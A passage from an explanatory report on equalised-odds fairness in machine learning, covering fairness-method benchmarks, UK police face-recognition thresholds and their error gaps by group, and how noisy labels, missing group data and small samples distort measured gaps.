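The before-and-after figures also don't isolate the effect of the fairness constraint, because the goal changed too. The original models used the default threshold, which suits minimising overall errors. Narla set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate.

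The difference between accuracy and balanced accuracy is large when the positive outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that never predicts default is 95% accurate and has no gap between groups in either error rate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Maximising balanced accuracy makes the model flag far more borrowers, so its error rates can differ between groups.

Something like this happened with the agricultural loans, where 5% of borrowers defaulted. In the demographic-parity runs, the share of borrowers flagged by gradient boosting rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% in each type of business. For consumer loans, it rose from under 4% to about 40%, twice the true default rate. The increase in the agricultural equalised-odds difference from 0.073 to 0.177 may therefore come as much from the new goal as from the fairness constraint. To separate the two effects, Narla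 would have needed a third set of runs that maximised balanced accuracy without any constraint.

### Models trained on private synthetic data

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) asked whether fairness methods still work when a model learns from artificial records. An organisation that can't share personal data may release these records instead, adding enough random noise when it generates them that no single person's data can influence them much. This guarantee is called differential privacy. The noise can obscure patterns that a model needs, and earlier research found that it often hurts small groups most.

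This benchmark compared eight fairness methods on four data sets, with three types of model and 12 levels of privacy, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. All the models were tested on real data. The post-processing methods were fitted on a separate set of real records, which avoids the training-data problem in Narla's study.

Equalised-odds post-processing was among the most reliable methods. At most levels of privacy, it consistently reduced the gaps the benchmark measured, with a limited loss of accuracy. Reject-option classification, which changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, did about as well. Methods that constrained training lost less accuracy but reduced the gaps less.

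The "calibrated" variant, from Pleiss and colleagues, was much less consistent. It sometimes kept accuracy high, but its effect depended on the data set and on which gap Angelozzi and Arcolezi measured. This is unsurprising, since the method doesn't aim to close both gaps. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of fairness methods, lists AIF360's version as having "No Fairness Guarantee".

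Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test with post-processing fitted on private synthetic records instead of real ones, and the ranking of the methods didn't change. They did this because using real records might have given post-processing an unfair advantage.

They also combined accuracy and fairness, weighted equally, in a single score. On this score, post-processing beat changes to the training data in 73% of comparisons and constrained training in 79%. The average advantage was small, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 0 is ideal. Each comparison used the better of the equalised-odds and reject-option results as the post-processing score, so these percentages don't describe the equalised-odds method alone.

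The benchmark also measures only part of equalised odds. Its "EOD" is the difference in true-positive rates between groups, and it reports no gap in false-positive rates. The equalised-odds method is designed to close both gaps, but the results show only that it reliably narrowed the true-positive gap.

### What these designs can establish

Cruz and Hardt compare methods at the same tolerance and on data that none of the methods has used, so their results can show which one makes the best use of a given set of scores. An untested method could still be better, because they could test only methods with usable software. Jiang and Dobriban include a post-processor that chooses its thresholds on the test data. No real lender could do this, but comparing other methods with it shows how much accuracy a better choice of thresholds could still gain from the same scores.

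A before-and-after design like Narla's is more useful for showing how a standard tool can go wrong than for measuring the effect of the fairness constraint. Even with results from a broad range of data, a lender can't know whether its own gaps will shrink without testing the adjusted rule on its own recent applicants, with enough repayers and defaulters in each group to measure those gaps.

All these experiments depend on the labels they use to count errors. Defrance and colleagues checked this with a rare dataset on 856 school pupils that included both people's predictions and the pupils' actual results. They trained models on the predictions, which were biased. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness when judged by those predictions did worse when judged by the actual results.

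The experiments also use past records, and the census models didn't decide anyone's income or insurance. Changing their thresholds didn't affect who applied or how officials responded to a score, and measuring those effects requires a system in use.

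## What happened to the error gaps when UK police changed a face-matching threshold?

British police forces share an intelligence system, the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million custody photographs. When officers have a picture of someone they can't identify, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can search those photographs for the same face. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the search was more likely to suggest the wrong person for some groups than for others. They ordered a higher matching threshold, then withdrew the order a month later.

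A laboratory test of the same algorithm, published in December 2025, gives both error rates for each group at five thresholds. It shows how changing the threshold can close one gap while opening the other.

### How a face search uses a threshold

The algorithm compares the officer's picture, known as the probe, with every photograph in the database and scores how alike each pair of faces is. It returns the highest-scoring photographs, up to a set number, and leaves out any that score below the threshold. A trained operator looks through the results and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer.

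Face-recognition specialists have their own names for the two error rates.

- The true positive identification rate covers searches for people who are in the database. It is the share of those searches that return the right person, and corresponds to the TPR.
- The false positive identification rate covers searches for people who are not in the database. It is the share of those searches that return anyone at all, and corresponds to the FPR.

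Unlike the lender's FPR, this one rises with the size of the database, because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. As long as the rate is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of photographs.

### Both gaps at five thresholds

The Home Office commissioned the test, which the National Physical Laboratory reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used 401 volunteers (extras from acting agencies and young police cadets) and about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

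With no threshold, the top result was the right person in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But the algorithm then also returns someone when the right person isn't in the database. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied a threshold. All figures are percentages, and the gaps are between the highest and lowest of the three groups.

| Threshold | TPR: Asian | TPR: Black | TPR: white | FPR: Asian | FPR: Black | FPR: white | TPR gap | FPR gap |
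|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 39.4 |
| 0.75 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 21.3 |
| 0.80 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.85 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 97.9 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm finds almost everyone who is in the database, whatever their group, and nearly all the disparity is in false positives. At 0.9, it produces no false positives but misses 13% of Black subjects, 9% of white subjects and 2% of Asian subjects. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 closes an FPR gap of 5.5 points and widens the TPR gap from 0.7 points to 11.

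The stricter threshold, 0.9, is less fair by the usual summaries. The average of the two gaps rises from 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points, and the larger gap doubles. In a weighted sum, 0.9 is fairer only if the TPR gap has less than about 35% of the weight. A threshold of 0.85 is fairer than both the old and new thresholds, whether measured by the average gap or the larger gap.

Error rates also differ between men and women of the same ethnic group. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPR is 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, Black men have the lowest TPR of any group, 83%, compared with 90% for Black women and 99% for Asian men. The FPR also varies with age. At 0.8, it is 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

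The algorithm is less accurate for Black subjects, and no shared threshold can fix that. White subjects at a threshold of 0.8 have both a higher TPR and a lower FPR than Black subjects at 0.85.

The white FPR of 0.04% is imprecise. Its standard error is also 0.04%, as one would expect if a single white volunteer had produced all the false positives. The rate is clearly much lower than for Black or Asian subjects, but one more false match could greatly change any estimate that it is "a hundred times" lower.

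The test's rates also do not carry over directly to police work. The real database has about a hundred times as many photographs, so an FPR of 0.04% in the test could become roughly 4%. A threshold that produced no false positives in the laboratory might well produce some in police use. The probes were also better than many police images, because the volunteers' faces were in view and mostly in focus.

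### Why the police reversed the change

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, made the reversal public, drawing on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. An earlier review by the same laboratory had found more incorrect suggestions for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed its decision the next month.

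Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters which threshold the police were using, so the change can't be matched to two rows of the table. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives the TPR at the police's operational setting as over 99%. In the laboratory's figures, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the FPR gap is at least 5.5 points.

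The fall from 56% to 14% in searches returning a match includes wrong matches as well as right ones, so the loss of true matches may be much smaller. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the true matches. Suppose the same were true of police searches, and every match still returned at the higher threshold was correct. Then the algorithm could have found the right person in only about 15% of all searches. The higher threshold would have lost about one true match per hundred searches, and the other 41 lost matches would all have been false.

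However, real probe images are often much worse than the laboratory's. A blurred picture of the right person can score lower than a sharp one, so a stricter threshold could have removed many more true matches than this calculation suggests. To judge whether the change was worth keeping, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct for each group. The drop in the number of leads isn't enough to judge this, because a lower threshold will always produce more leads.

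As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey. Nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

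### The people at risk are in the database

When a retrospective search returns a false match, the person whose custody photograph comes up may become a suspect. The error doesn't directly affect the unknown person in the probe, whereas a lender's error affects the applicant it misjudged. The FPRs in the table classify searches by the group of the person in the probe, so they measure the risk to people with custody photographs only indirectly.

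They are still informative, because most false matches are from the same group as the probe. But the number of false matches in each group also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the combined effect by reweighting its searches to match police arrest figures. The table shows who appears as the top false match after this reweighting.

| | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches, no threshold | Share of top false matches, threshold 0.7 |
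|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.7, Black women are about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false matches. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false matches for everyone but makes the groups' shares of them more unequal. With no threshold, every search for someone outside the database produces a false match, and at 0.7 only 13% do. These figures assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one probably doesn't have.

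Misses harm different people, such as the victims of a crime that goes unsolved. The police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, where a miss harms the person in the probe image or their family.

### A different algorithm, and an official rule

Live facial recognition works the other way round, with cameras scanning people in the street and alerting the police when a face resembles someone on a watchlist. Here a false positive does affect the person the cameras scanned. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police over one such mistake. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

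The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested an algorithm of this type using the same 401 volunteers. In 2022 they had walked past police cameras among ordinary crowds in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. The laboratory ran the footage against a watchlist of 180,000 faces. The Corsight algorithm's thresholds are on a different scale from the database algorithm's, so the numbers can't be compared.

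| Threshold | TPR: Asian | TPR: Black | TPR: white | FPR: Asian | FPR: Black | FPR: white | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 97% | 94% | 3.27% | 6.98% | 0.30% | not reported |
| 45 | 95% | 96% | 92% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% | 48 |
| 50 | 93% | 93% | 90% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0.00% | 21 |
| 55 | 91% | 91% | 88% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.00% | 7 |
| 60 | 89% | 88% | 85% | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.00% | 2 |
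| 63 | 85% | 84% | 81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |

As before, a higher threshold closes the FPR gap but lowers the TPR for everyone. This time the TPR gap doesn't widen. It stays at 3 or 4 points throughout, with white subjects the most likely to be missed. Whether closing one gap widens the other therefore depends on the algorithm, and the police can find out only by measuring both. The comparison between groups is complicated because more of the Black volunteers took part on the day when the TPR was highest overall.

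The laboratory also had to decide which of these thresholds to call "equitable". Its rule has two steps:

1. If the differences between groups are not statistically significant, the system is equitable.
2. If they are significant, it is still equitable provided that they are inconsequential for the people affected. For false alerts, the laboratory takes its limit from College of Policing guidance, which suggests an FPR below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. The system fails if any group is above that.

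The second step is applied to realistic watchlists, which are smaller than the one in the test. The laboratory expects the FPR to fall tenfold with 18,000 faces and a hundredfold with 1,800. Black women had the highest FPR, and their results decide the verdict:

| Threshold | FPR for Black women, 18,000 faces | Verdict | FPR for Black women, 1,800 faces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.267% | Not equitable | 0.027% | Equitable |
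| 45 | 0.502% | Not equitable | 0.051% | Equitable |
| 40 | 1.024% | Not equitable | 0.103% | Not equitable |

This requirement is much weaker than equalised odds. It caps the worst-off group's FPR, so one group can have many times the FPR of another as long as both are below 1 in 1,000. Shortening the watchlist can turn a fail into a pass without changing the ratio between the groups. That may be reasonable, since a very small risk is less worrying even if it is unequal, but then "equitable" means something close to "safe enough for every group".

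The rule also treats the two gaps differently. The laboratory considers false alerts a greater concern than misses for the people affected, because an alert may lead an officer to stop them. It sets no numerical limit for the TPR, so the rule doesn't specify when a significant TPR gap would count as consequential.

### Seven false alerts

The National Physical Laboratory calls the algorithm equitable at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, because the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The false-positive rate was 0.54% for Black subjects and zero for white subjects. The p-value was 0.24, meaning that if the groups had equal rates, differences at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such tests.

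That is weak evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that the rates are equal. The only seven false alerts came from three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The rates imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven, since an average of 0.83% over 60 Black women equals 50% for one of them, or about half of her ten walks. One more volunteer like her, in any group, would have changed the results considerably.

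The laboratory acknowledges that the test produced too few alerts to reveal a difference at this threshold. Its standard errors give a rough 95% range of zero to about 1.5% for Black subjects, so the true gap could be zero or nearly three times the observed gap.

Equality looks unlikely given the results at lower thresholds, where there were more alerts. At a threshold of 40, the FPR for Black subjects was 2.4 times the overall rate, and the difference was highly significant. At 45, 50 and 55, the ratio was between 2.9 and 3.3. The relative disparity didn't shrink as the threshold rose, but the alerts became too few to detect it.

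Step 1 of the rule therefore perversely makes a system more likely to count as equitable when the test is smaller. With 40 volunteers instead of 401, the algorithm might have passed at every threshold. A better rule would require the upper end of each group's plausible range to be under the limit. At a threshold of 55 with 18,000 faces, the estimate for Black women is 0.083%, just below 1 in 1,000, but its range extends to about 0.25%, so the system would fail until a larger test narrowed the range. With 1,800 faces instead of 18,000, it would pass easily.

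### The position in late 2026

The Home Office justified continuing to use the database algorithm by pointing to human checks. Its *Summary* stresses that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that trained staff review every result and look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office also announced that the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, would examine how this worked in practice.

The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account, some investigators didn't know that matches were only intelligence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors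 found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings weaken the argument for the lower threshold. A lower threshold gives reviewers more false matches to reject, and more of them are of Black and Asian people. If reviewers reject nearly all the false matches, the FPR gap does limited harm. But if some officers treat a match as proof, Black and Asian people will be wrongly arrested or questioned at a higher rate.

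CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, gives figures from the inspection. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than both the 14% under the stricter threshold and the earlier 56%, although the figures may not cover exactly the same searches. The 74% rate doesn't suggest that forces have gone back to the stricter setting.

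The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm made by the biometrics company IDEMIA. In December 2025, the department planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. Inspectors still found bias in November, so either the new algorithm had not yet replaced the old one during the period they examined, or it had not solved the problem. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspection report, promises legislation and a new independent body with powers to enforce standards.

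A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The *Summary* says only that the police can use it at settings where there is no significant variation between groups. The Corsight test raises the question of how many false positives that finding rests on. Forces may also reject those settings, as they did an earlier threshold that reduced the bias but gave them too few leads.

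## What if labels, group records or samples are unreliable?

The National Physical Laboratory knew who every volunteer was, so it could tell a right match from a wrong one. Courts and lenders rarely have data that good. Some outcomes are missing or recorded wrongly, group records are incomplete, and samples can be small. Any of these problems can hide a real gap in error rates between groups or create a false one.

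### When the recorded outcome is wrong

COMPAS predicts re-offending, but ProPublica could check only who was arrested again. Someone who commits another crime and isn't caught counts in the data as not having re-offended.

Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, A and B, and the police re-arrest 400 in each. In both groups, a risk tool had labelled 280 of the 400 and 180 of the other 600 as high-risk. The measured TPR is 0.70 and the measured FPR is 0.30 in both groups, so equalised odds appears to hold. But suppose the police catch everyone who re-offends in group A and miss 100 re-offenders in group B. Group B's true rates then depend on how many of those 100 the tool had labelled high-risk.

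| Share of uncaught re-offenders labelled high-risk | True TPR, group B | True FPR, group B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 380/500 = 0.76 | 80/500 = 0.16 |
| 70% | 350/500 = 0.70 | 110/500 = 0.22 |
| 30% | 310/500 = 0.62 | 150/500 = 0.30 |
| None | 280/500 = 0.56 | 180/500 = 0.36 |

Group A's true rates are still 0.70 and 0.30. Group B matches the 0.70 rate only at 70% and the 0.30 rate only at 30%, so the groups always differ in at least one rate.

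*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this kind of reasoning to re-examine COMPAS. It cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing matters less.

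They ask what would follow if white defendants re-offended as often as Black defendants but escaped arrest more often. About 12% of white defendants would then be uncaught re-offenders. With ProPublica's counts, their formulas put the true false-positive rate for white defendants between 5% and 29%, and the false-negative rate between 37% and 60%, depending on how many of the uncaught re-offenders COMPAS had rated as higher risk. The rates for Black defendants are 45% and 28%, so both gaps would remain at this cut-off even with equal base rates. Both would be wider than ProPublica measured if COMPAS had rated between 23% and 52% of the uncaught re-offenders as higher risk, and no percentage would narrow both.

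This calculation assumes that the police arrest nobody wrongly and catch every Black re-offender, but Fogliato and colleagues report that dropping those assumptions doesn't change the overall conclusion. They also find that the evidence for COMPAS's calibration is fragile, since COMPAS would fail the test if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had re-offended without being caught.

According to *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the true labels if labels are wrong equally often in every group. The proof assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the decision is unrelated to the true label. In the court example, the tool would then be no more likely to flag people who re-offended without being caught than people who did not re-offend, which would be surprising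 for a tool that predicts re-offending.

Without that assumption, equal label errors can still distort the measured gaps when base rates differ. Suppose a tool has a true TPR of 0.70 and a true FPR of 0.30 in both groups, the base rates are 50% and 20%, and a random quarter of re-offenders in each group escape arrest. The measured TPRs are still equal, but the measured FPRs are 0.38 and 0.32.

### When nobody sees the outcome

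A lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden, such as a disease in an untested patient, from outcomes that never occur, such as repayment of a refused loan.

Error rates calculated from approved applicants only are useless for checking the rule that approved them. Those applicants all got a positive decision, so the TPR and the FPR are both 1 in every group, and equalised odds seems to hold perfectly. These error rates can also mislead a lender that wants to test a new rule. Suppose the lender has been using the shared middle threshold and is considering the high one.

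| High threshold | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, approved applicants only | 300/400 = 0.75 | 80/120 = 0.67 | 0.08 |
| TPR, all applicants | 300/500 = 0.60 | 80/200 = 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FPR, approved applicants only | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/120 = 0.33 | 0.17 |
| FPR, all applicants | 50/500 = 0.10 | 40/800 = 0.05 | 0.05 |

The FPR gap is twice the TPR gap among approved applicants, but the TPR gap is four times the FPR gap among all applicants. A lender that chose its weights using data on approved applicants could easily prioritise the wrong gap.

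The true gaps can't be recovered from such data without an assumption about the people the lender refused, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out. A common approach is to train a model on approved applicants and use it to estimate how many of the refused ones would have repaid. This works if approved and refused applicants with the same records are equally likely to repay. It can fail if loan officers also acted on something not in the records, such as an applicant's manner at interview.

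Bail decisions have the same problem, because we can't observe whether a detained defendant would have re-offended if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have re-offended.

The most reliable remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the lender would normally refuse. This is expensive because about 89 of every 100 such applicants in group B would default. A court could release a random sample of defendants, but that would be much harder to justify.

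### Wrong or missing group records

In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern study what happens when Hardt and colleagues' adjustment for yes-or-no decisions is fitted on records that put some people in the wrong group. They assume that the true group is known when the adjustment is applied. This could be the case if a company fitted it on purchased data and then asked applicants for their group directly.

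They prove that neither gap grows under two conditions:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, recording errors are equally common for those the model approved and those it refused.
- For each outcome, the share of group A recorded as B and the share of group B recorded as A add up to no more than 1, and neither share is 1.

If the two shares add up to less than 1, any existing gap shrinks. Suppose the lender's old records put a random 20% of each group in the wrong group, so the shares add up to 0.40. The recorded groups look more alike than the real ones, so the method makes a smaller correction. It keeps 87% of group A's approvals instead of 75%, and also approves about 0.5% of the group B applicants who failed.

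| Middle-threshold decisions | TPR gap | FPR gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.20 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Adjustment fitted with 20% of groups wrong | 0.09 | 0.02 | 22.1% |
| Adjustment fitted with correct groups | 0 | 0 | 23.75% |

Equalising the rates with bad records therefore removes only part of the gap, but it also lowers accuracy less than it would with good records. Awasthi and colleagues usually found this in their experiments but could prove it only for a special balanced case.

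If either condition fails, the adjustment can widen a gap. On a census income data set, the gaps grew sharply when recording errors affected only people the model had misclassified. For a lender, random clerical mistakes are therefore less of a concern than group records that are less accurate for the people its model misclassifies.

In a more realistic test, they predicted 1,885 people's gender from two personality scores, and the prediction was wrong 40% of the time. They then used the predicted gender to adjust models of drug use. For amphetamines, the TPR gap fell only from 0.085 to 0.076 and the FPR gap from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the FPR gap rose from 0.052 to 0.073. They attribute the rise to the small sample, because the gap also grew when they used people's true gender.

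Some records don't include a person's group. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid race and sex labels from several fairness methods, including equalised-odds thresholds, on four census tasks. An automated audit then recommended one of the methods. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all the labels changed it in 54%. The reruns also used different samples of people, so the comparison isn't exact. Tomar kept the full labels for measuring the gaps, so the result doesn't show that an auditor can measure those gaps without group data.

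Auditors who lack group data often guess each person's race from details such as surname and address. The lender's 20% recording errors would shrink the measured TPR gap from 0.20 to 0.10, because each recorded group mixes the two real ones. Such a proxy can also exaggerate a gap. If an address-based guess counts richer members of group B as group A, those left in recorded group B are poorer and perhaps more likely to be refused. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds similar mixing in audits that use regression, and recommends treating the results as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

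When group membership is uncertain, a range is better than a single figure. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the error in false-positive and false-negative rates calculated from probabilities of group membership, and gives a plausible range for that error. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) covers cases where group data is held in a separate data set, and works out every combination of group, decision and outcome that is consistent with both sources.

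### How precise is a measured gap?

Even perfect records give only an estimate of each rate. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. A group's TPR depends only on its positives, so if n is the number of positives in each group,

standard error of the TPR gap = √[TPR(A) × (1 − TPR(A)) ÷ n(A) + TPR(B) × (1 − TPR(B)) ÷ n(B)]

The formula for the FPR gap is the same, with FPRs and negatives.

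Suppose an auditor's sample has 400 repayers in group A and 40 in group B, with TPRs of 0.80 and 0.60. The standard error of the gap is √(0.16/400 + 0.24/40) = 0.08, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.20 runs from about 0.04 to 0.36. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B, so having ten times as many repayers in group A would reduce the standard error only to 0.078. To estimate the gap to within 0.05, the auditor would need about 960 repayers in group B, which means sampling 4,800 of its members.

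If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the same sample has 400 defaulters in group A and 160 in group B. With FPRs of 0.20 and 0.15, the gap is 0.05 and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12. The auditor can be fairly sure there is a TPR gap but can't rule out equal FPRs.

The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare, as in the police tests. If the lender refused none of 40 repayers, the formula would give a standard error of zero for that group, even though its true refusal rate could be as high as 7%. Other methods of calculating intervals work better in such cases.

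A large data set can still contain few relevant people. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), a sample of 10,000 people produced only 41 predicted surgeons in the test data. The gender gap in the true-positive rate for surgeons usually had the same sign, but it was reversed in some samples of this size. In *KAISEN* (2026), Roy, Girmachew and Chavan recommend comparing each gap with the smallest gap the sample could detect. In their simulated medical data, this comparison predicted statistical significance better than the size of the gap did.

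### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Suppose both groups have a true TPR of 0.70. Their measured TPRs will still differ by chance, and because an absolute gap counts a difference in either direction as positive, these differences don't cancel out on average. With 400 repayers in one group and 40 in the other, the average measured gap would be about 0.06. Reporting the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap raises the average further.

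The problem gets worse with more groups, because the largest gap is between the highest and lowest estimated rates, and more groups make extreme estimates more likely by chance. The table assumes that every group has 40 positives and a true TPR of 0.70.

| Number of groups | True largest gap | Average measured largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.22 |

Tiny groups make it worse still, as with the gap of 1.000 that Narla measured on COMPAS.

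In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) find this upward bias in all six summaries they test, including the largest gap and the average distance from the mean. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age groups simply because there are more languages.

To correct for this, they measure the variance of the rates across groups and subtract the part that chance would produce. That part is roughly the average over all groups of rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n, where n is the number of cases used to calculate the group's rate.

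A confidence interval for the result takes more care to calculate. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the original one and recalculates the result each time. But redrawing adds chance variation to what was already in the original sample. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups of 50 people, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never included the true value of zero. When Lum and colleagues also subtracted the variation added by redrawing, the intervals included zero 99.7% of the time. On census income data, this correction removed apparently clear evidence of differences in true-positive rates by race and by age.

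A simpler safeguard is to split the test data, find the two groups with the largest gap in one half, and measure the gap between them in the other. The second measurement is less precise, but the search doesn't inflate it. Fresh data also help when a lender tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps those with the smallest measured gap, because luck will have made some of them look fairer than they are.

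Confidence intervals can also change an organisation's incentives. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) builds fairness measures from hypothesis tests and finds that they encourage developers to collect more data on small groups. The National Physical Laboratory's rule discourages this, because it passes any system without a statistically significant gap.

### When the population changes

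Equalised odds still holds when only the base rates change, as in Asiaee and Aryan's hospital example, but it can fail when the kinds of people who repay or default change. Suppose the lender has brought both groups to an FPR of 0.15 and a TPR of 0.60, and then 50 new repayers with short credit histories join the 200 in group B. If the lender keeps the same thresholds and approves only 15 of the 50, group B's TPR falls to 135/250 = 0.54, which is 0.06 below the other group's.

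Using a rule in a new place seems riskier than keeping it for a few years. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) adjusted income-prediction models for demographic parity in one American state and tested them in the others, where parity often failed. A model fitted on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its approval rates stayed about as equal as before. The main results don't cover equalised odds, and four fairly calm years are weak evidence of what would happen in a recession or a pandemic.

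A medical model's fairness can change unpredictably when the model is used on data from a new source. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compared models' fairness on data like their training data with their fairness on data from elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, models that were fairer on the familiar data tended to be less fair on the new data. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

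*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tested a model of prolonged opioid use on patients from another health system, where such use was more common. The gaps between subgroups in how well the model ranked patients grew. The study attributes this to the higher rate of prolonged use, but a change in base rates alone wouldn't have affected the groups' ROC curves, so the patients must have differed in other ways too.

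Regular monitoring can catch such changes. Narla tested an alarm that adds up how far the demographic parity gap exceeds 0.1 over successive checks. It quickly flagged nine of 21 adjusted models because their gaps had never fallen below 0.1, and it flagged five more within eight checks of the start of a simulated shift. When Roy and colleagues monitored the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps in simulated patients, false alarms and missed shifts depended mostly on which random sample of patients they used. An alarm level tuned on one sample didn't work reliably on another.

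The lender also has to wait for outcomes before it can measure error rates. If default means falling behind within 18 to 24 months, a gap could harm applicants for two years before the lender can measure it. Asiaee and Aryan show how to estimate current error rates from old outcomes and new applications, but their method assumes that the model still scores repayers and defaulters in each group as it did before, so it would miss the group B repayers with short credit histories. The lender could spot them sooner by checking whether the mix of applicants and their scores has changed, but it would need repayment records to measure how far the TPR had fallen.

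## Is it fair, and lawful, to use a different threshold for each group?

Even with perfect labels and large samples, a gap in error rates may not indicate unfair treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the best-known argument for this view in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They think a decision maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same risk threshold to everyone. Groups contain different mixes of high-risk and low-risk people, so this rule gives them different error rates even though it treats people of equal risk alike.

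### One risk threshold, two sets of error rates

Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact chance of committing a violent crime if released, and detains everyone whose risk is above 55%. Two groups, J and K, have 1,000 defendants each.

| | Group J | Group K |
|---|---|---|
| 70% risk (detained) | 400 | 200 |
| 40% risk (released) | 200 | 100 |
| 10% risk (released) | 400 | 700 |
| Would commit a violent crime | 400 | 250 |
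| TPR | 280/400 = 0.70 | 140/250 = 0.56 |
| FPR | 120/600 = 0.20 | 60/750 = 0.08 |

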